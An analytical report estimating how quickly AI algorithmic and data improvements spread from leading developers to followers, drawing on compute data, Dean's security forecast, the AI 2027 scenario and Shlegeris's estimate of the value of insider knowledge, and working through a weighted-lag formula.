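DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a rough check of the MIRI researcher's range. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Compute therefore fell 6.8-fold between the two releases, or about 15x a year, which is just below the low end of the range. OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed to reach that level of capability in August 2025, in which case the true fall was slower.

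A critic first objected in the comments that a few unusual models drove the result. Dropping two of them lowered the average slope from 1.76 to 1.64, or from 58x to 44x a year, mostly because of xAI's Grok 3. The critic then withdrew the strong form of this objection, because the median did not depend on these models and several levels without them still gave slopes equivalent to 17x to 26x a year. Most closed models are missing because nobody has good estimates of their compute, and the critic expected their absence to make the measured rate too low.

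Other problems make the estimate too high. Developers of later models may have fitted them more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the training text. Later models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which use more compute per answer. The MIRI researcher asked why reasoning should not count as progress like any other method. The critic replied that training compute is no longer a good proxy for total cost, because developers can now spend less on training and more on each answer. The critic still agreed that 3x a year is too low for catching up.

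Much of the disagreement comes from comparing how fast developers reach new capabilities with how fast they match old ones. A developer matching an old capability can distil from models that already have it, while one pushing the frontier has no better model to copy. Distillation therefore helps developers catch up faster without reducing the resources needed to reach new capabilities. I would trust the low end of the range more than the high end, but I would not use either to estimate how fast the leaders' own methods improve.

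A fast fall in cost may not bring followers closer to the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability when training becomes more efficient. The performance effect is that every developer who gets the improvement can also build something better with the compute it has, and the leader has the most compute.

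If a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and both adopt a method with a multiplier of 3, their effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. In the equation, immediate sharing of every method would make K zero but leave C unchanged, so a follower with a third of the leader's compute would stay six months behind if nothing else helped it. Distillation does narrow the gap, because only the follower has a better model to learn from.

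## Two forecasts of how fast secrets spread, and a calculation by kind of gain

The gap between two companies' models is a poor measure of how long a method took to pass from one to the other, because chips, release dates and distillation also affect the gap. Two forecasts deal with the secrets directly. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how well leading AI companies could protect a month's worth of algorithmic secrets. Buck Shlegeris guessed in May 2026 how much an outsider would gain from seeing a company's private information. Neither forecast gives separate lags for architectural and data gains, but an overall lag depends heavily on the difference between those two lags.

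### A month's secrets in ten kilobytes

Dean wrote his forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario he published in April 2025 with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three others. In the scenario, two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, race to build superhuman AI.

Dean defines a month's secrets as the most useful 10 kilobytes of sensitive text, either code or plain language, from everything a company learned in the past month. That is roughly 1,700 English words. An attacker succeeds by obtaining more than a tenth of it (about 170 words).

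He then grades each company's protection from 1 to 5, adapting a scale that RAND devised for model weights. A company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping attackers of the corresponding strength. These attackers are professional hackers with up to $10,000 at level 2, criminal groups and insiders with up to $1 million at level 3, and the most capable states with up to $1 billion at level 5. The table gives his figures for OpenBrain.

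| Date | Protection of secrets | Employees with access | Employees leaking to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Level 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | Level 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | Level 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | Level 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | Level 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | Level 5 | 100 | 0 |

The figures for leaking employees are guesses. Dean started by assuming that 0.5% of staff leak, which he considers roughly consistent with the share of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. He also polled ten participants in a security session, who gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person.

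His test for a successful theft uses the top 10 KB, but one of his definitions of an employee with access uses the top 20 KB, so the two parts of the forecast may concern different information. The text also puts level 5 in 2028, while the table has it by December 2027.

Dean argues that secrets are harder to protect than weights, partly because there is so much less to move. He compares 1 KB of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights and puts the difference at around a million times. It is actually about two billion:

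2 × 10¹² bytes / 10³ bytes = 2 × 10⁹

The correction strengthens his argument, although the exact ratio hardly matters once a secret is short enough for an employee to remember.

A limit in kilobytes is also a poor measure of how much value has leaked. The sentence "Train a classifier to pick the useful pages" takes up 43 bytes. A company could lose that idea and twenty others of the same length without exceeding the 1 KB limit, even if they were its best ideas that month.

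### Routine leaks and a six-month gap

Secrets leak throughout *AI 2027*. In early 2025, leaked secrets are the worst security failure OpenBrain faces. By 2026, OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's research by 50%, and theft of the model's weights becomes a bigger danger. Chinese intelligence keeps up a "constant low-level poaching" of secrets, but stealing the weights is far harder, and it might manage that only once.

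In the scenario, DeepCent is nevertheless about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, largely because China is short of chips and holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. China also begins to fall behind in algorithms because its weaker models speed up its research less. Russian spies routinely obtain American secrets too, but these are of little use to Russia because it has no major AI project.

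In the scenario, some secrets reach China almost continuously while its models stay six months behind, so the six months can't be used as the time secrets take to leak. Most of the recent tests of real models show a similar gap, but that doesn't confirm the scenario's account of how secrets spread.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote how they compared real companies. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the full version of o1. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was longer, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before the launch. They measure the gap from when OpenAI had the capability, which is the right way to measure a lead, but they had to guess that date.

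*AI 2027* also describes one possible future. Its authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to become as capable as people at almost everything, though their median dates were somewhat later. If research takes longer, the dates in Dean's table would presumably be later too, since he expects AI to replace many of the researchers who now have access.

### Data gains that don't fit into ten kilobytes

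Some data gains fit Dean's definition easily. A filtering rule can be a single sentence, and a list of fifty data sources with their shares of the mix takes about 1 KB at 20 characters a line. But a trained filter is usually too big, since 10 KB holds only 5,000 parameters at two bytes each. The datasets themselves are far bigger. The sizes below assume 200 characters for each mathematics problem and four bytes for each token.

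| Item | Approximate size | Multiple of 1 KB |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence filtering rule | 43 bytes | 0.04 |
| Fifty sources and their shares | 1 KB | 1 |
| 26,000 mathematics problems, as many as DeepSeek listed for R1 | 5.2 MB | 5,200 |
| Model weights, by Dean's figure | 2 TB | 2 billion |
| 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on | 59 TB | 59 billion |

A set of reinforcement learning problems is thousands of times larger than a month's stolen secrets in Dean's sense, but much smaller than the weights. A pretraining corpus is about 30 times larger than the weights. Arguments about how easily secrets leak apply to the first two rows and perhaps to the problem set, but not to the corpus.

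Data plays a large role in *AI 2027* itself. In January 2027, OpenBrain is spending billions of dollars on people who record themselves solving long tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the spending at $4 billion a year, based on 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. That is 40 million hours of work a year, and if each hour produced only 10 KB of text, the total would be 400 gigabytes, 400 million times the amount that counts as a successful theft. Even if DeepCent learned overnight that OpenBrain was doing this, it could still need a year and a great deal of money to do the same.

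Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving raw datasets out of their definition. But the insights they count range from a few sentences to a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 10,000 lines come to 400 KB, so some insights that have nothing to do with data don't fit Dean's definition either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Dean's forecast as an example of a quantitative approach but choose a qualitative one.

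Ranking text by usefulness and keeping only the top 10 KB selects short ideas, because they have the most value per byte. Short ideas also leak most easily. The forecast is therefore best read as applying to short ideas, many of them architectural, and it gives little basis for estimating a lag in data.

### What 2.5 months of foresight measures

As ways of learning more about AI, Shlegeris would be indifferent between taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would see what its employees see, and having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know roughly 2.5 months from now. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

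Shlegeris judges information by how much it helps him make AI go well. By that standard, the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety training and how companies respond to problems with their models. Early news of a model's capabilities comes next, followed by advances in algorithms and architecture. A secret data filter that cut training compute to a third might be worth almost nothing to him if it didn't change which safety research he should do, even though it would be very valuable to a competitor.

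He also counts rumours as semi-public information, and a good deal had already leaked to him, so the 2.5 months cover only the rest. Someone who relied on papers and news would gain more from the job. Hearing a rumour about a method is also far from being able to use it. A safety researcher who heard in 2024 that OpenAI was applying reinforcement learning to chains of thought had most of what they needed, but a rival who heard the same thing still had to find suitable problems and make the training work.

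Even a secret that matters for safety can stay hidden for much longer than 2.5 months. Suppose 30 equally useful facts come out of the industry every month, 10 of them from one company, and that company keeps each fact secret for L months. At any time it holds 10L secrets. An employee who sees 60% of them knows 6L facts that outsiders don't, whereas the crystal ball reveals 30n. The two are equally valuable when

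6L = 30n, so L = 5n

For n = 2.5, the company keeps its secrets for 12.5 months on average. If it produced 20 of the 30 facts and the employee saw 90% of its secrets, L would be only a little over four months. The numbers are invented, but Shlegeris mentions both effects. Employees have to wait for news about competitors just as outsiders do, and he thinks a technical employee closes more than half the gap between an outsider and the chief executive. His figure of 2.5 months is therefore compatible with a lag of a few months or a year.

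Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink for now, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. He thinks it could grow again if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that it no longer needs to release its best models. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain likewise releases Agent-1 but keeps its successor for internal research, citing the dangers. Both forecasts suggest that a lag measured in 2025 or 2026 may be shorter than the lag in the period when it matters most.

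The economist Edwin Mansfield came closer to measuring leakage in 1985, when he used data from 100 American firms to study how soon information reached rivals. Rivals generally had information about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and details of a new product or process leaked within about a year. These weren't AI companies, and knowing how a process works is easier than running it. Still, his findings make a year a reasonable trial value for improvements that developers try to protect.

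### An overall lag weighted by growth

If architectural and data gains spread at different speeds, the overall lag is an average of the two lags, weighted by how fast each kind of gain grows. Growth is measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The calculation here is this report's own, not taken from either forecast, and it uses assumed lags.

Let g_A and g_D be the yearly logarithmic growth from architecture and data at the leading company, and let T_A and T_D be the lags with which a follower gets them. The clock starts when the leader has an improvement and stops when the follower can use it. The overall lag is

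T = (g_A × T_A + g_D × T_D) / (g_A + g_D)

In the experiment with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, changes in architecture improved efficiency by 1.24x a year, and changes in data improved it by 1.51x a year. Suppose architectural gains take 3 months to reach the follower and data gains take 12.

1. The growth rates are ln 1.24 = 0.215 and ln 1.51 = 0.412 a year, or 0.627 together.
2. The follower lacks a quarter of a year of architectural progress, 0.215 × 0.25 = 0.054, and a full year of data progress, 0.412.
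3. The total shortfall is 0.466. The leader needs 0.466 / 0.627 = 0.74 years to gain that much, so the follower is about 8.9 months behind.

With a shortfall of 0.466, the follower would need about 1.6 times (e^0.466) the leader's compute to train an equally good model.

With lags of 3 and 12 months, the formula for the overall lag reduces to T = 3 + 9w, where w is data's share of the logarithmic growth. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share adds 0.9 months to the overall lag.

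| Share of data in growth | Lag for architecture | Lag for data | Overall lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 3 months | 12 months | 8.9 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| 66% | 3 months | 4 months | 3.7 months |
| 66% | 6 months | 12 months | 9.9 months |
| 66% | 3 months | 24 months | 16.8 months |

The lag for data affects the result most. Doubling it adds almost eight months, while doubling the lag for architecture adds only one. Unfortunately, outsiders can best estimate the lag for architecture, which affects the result least.

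The third row assumes that distillation cuts the lag for data to 4 months. That lag is probably too short, because distillation passes on mainly the benefits of post-training data, and the 1.51x comes from pretraining data. If distillation shortened the lag to 4 months for half of the data gains and left the other half at 12, the average lag for data would be 8 months and the overall lag would be 6.3 months.

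The growth rates don't include post-training, though the formula works for any number of kinds of gain. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast post-training improves efficiency or how long its gains take to reach the follower. If it doubled efficiency each year and its gains reached the follower after 5 months, the overall lag in the first row would fall from 8.9 to 6.9 months.

### Counting only the improvements that came out

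A researcher who estimates lags from published improvements will get too low a figure if others remain secret. Suppose a company makes ten improvements of equal value. Six appear after 3 months, and the other four are still secret after 24. The average for the published ones is 3 months. The average for all ten is at least

(6 × 3 + 4 × 24) / 10 = 11.4 months

The average is a lower bound because the last four lags haven't ended. If those improvements came out at 36 months, the average would be 16.2 months, and if one of them never came out, there would be no finite average. Statisticians call such lags censored and can handle them by estimating the share of improvements still secret at each age, which here is 40% at 24 months. But they would need to know that the four secret improvements exist, and only the company knows that.

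Reporting the median wouldn't help because six of the ten lags are 3 months, which makes the median 3 months however long the other four are.

The bias grows if the secret improvements are the larger ones. If each of the six published improvements has a multiplier of 1.1 and each of the four secret ones has 1.5, the average weighted by logarithmic gain is at least 18.5 months. A company that chooses what to withhold would presumably withhold its larger improvements.

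Estimates of how long improvements take to spread are most likely to be too short for the newest models, even if every improvement eventually becomes public. If half of all improvements take 3 months to appear and half take 24, a researcher who looks a year after their discovery will find only the faster half and conclude that the average is 3 months, when it is actually 13.5.

An improvement that is absent from the literature may still have reached a rival through a new employee or the rival's own experiments. The 11.4 months are a lower limit on the average time improvements take to reach competitors only if competitors don't know the four unpublished improvements either. If competitors learned two of them after 6 months, the average lag would be at least 7.8 months. Interviews with people who have worked at both companies could establish whether competitors knew, if their contracts allowed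 them to answer.

The bias also affects the weighted formula. Someone who measured a lag of 3 months from published papers on model architecture, and applied it to data as well, would get an overall lag of 3 months instead of the 8.9 months that the assumptions above give.

### Assumptions that could fail

The formula treats the two kinds of gain as independent. In the small-model experiment they overlapped, and data's share of the joint gain ranged from 52% to 92%. With a lag of 12 months for data and 3 months for the other kind, that range alone gives an overall lag between 7.7 and 11.3 months. A follower could also receive a new architecture but gain little from it until the right data arrived.

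Unequal compute is a bigger complication, because the formula measures the lag in methods, not in finished models. Epoch AI estimates that many Chinese and open-model developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. If the leader's training compute grows 3x a year and its methods improve at the rates used here, the combined logarithmic growth rate is 1.73 a year. Having a tenth of the compute then puts the follower 16 months behind, and the 8.9-month lag in methods adds only another 3 months. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute was the main factor at the frontier.

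Real followers are much less than 19 months behind on most tests, so at least one of these inputs must be wrong for them. The growth rates are the most likely to be wrong, because they come from very small models and leave out post-training. Faster progress in methods would mean that a given shortage of compute puts followers fewer months behind. Distillation and tests that overstate followers' capabilities could also explain some of the difference.

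A follower with few chips can also gain less than the leader from the same methods, even if it learns them immediately, because some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs.

Followers may adopt only part of an improvement. In results that Epoch AI collected, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%. On MATH, which is easier, the smaller model scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. The same distillation effort can therefore transfer most of one skill and little of another. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would probably not do this if they could copy finished recipes.

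If part of each gain never reaches the follower, the lag grows over time. Suppose the follower gets all architectural gains after 3 months, but gets only 80% of each year's logarithmic data gain, after 12 months, and never gets the rest. It is 8.9 months behind after the first year and 15.2 months behind after the fifth. A single measurement of the lag would not show that it was growing.

The formula also counts every discovery as the leader's, but Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute also copy from those with less, especially when those smaller users of compute publish their methods. Methods like DeepSeek's latent attention could spread this way. If a fifth of architectural gains began with the follower and reached the leader 3 months later, the average lag for architecture would drop to 1.8 months. The overall lag would fall only from 8.9 to 8.5 months, because data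 has more weight.

Finally, the growth rates may not stay constant. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's second AI system triples the speed of its algorithmic research. If both kinds of progress ran three times as fast throughout the 8.9-month lag, a follower would need about 4 times the leader's compute to match it, up from 1.6 times. Shlegeris makes the same point about his own estimate, since two months of inside information would contain far more than it does now if research sped up.
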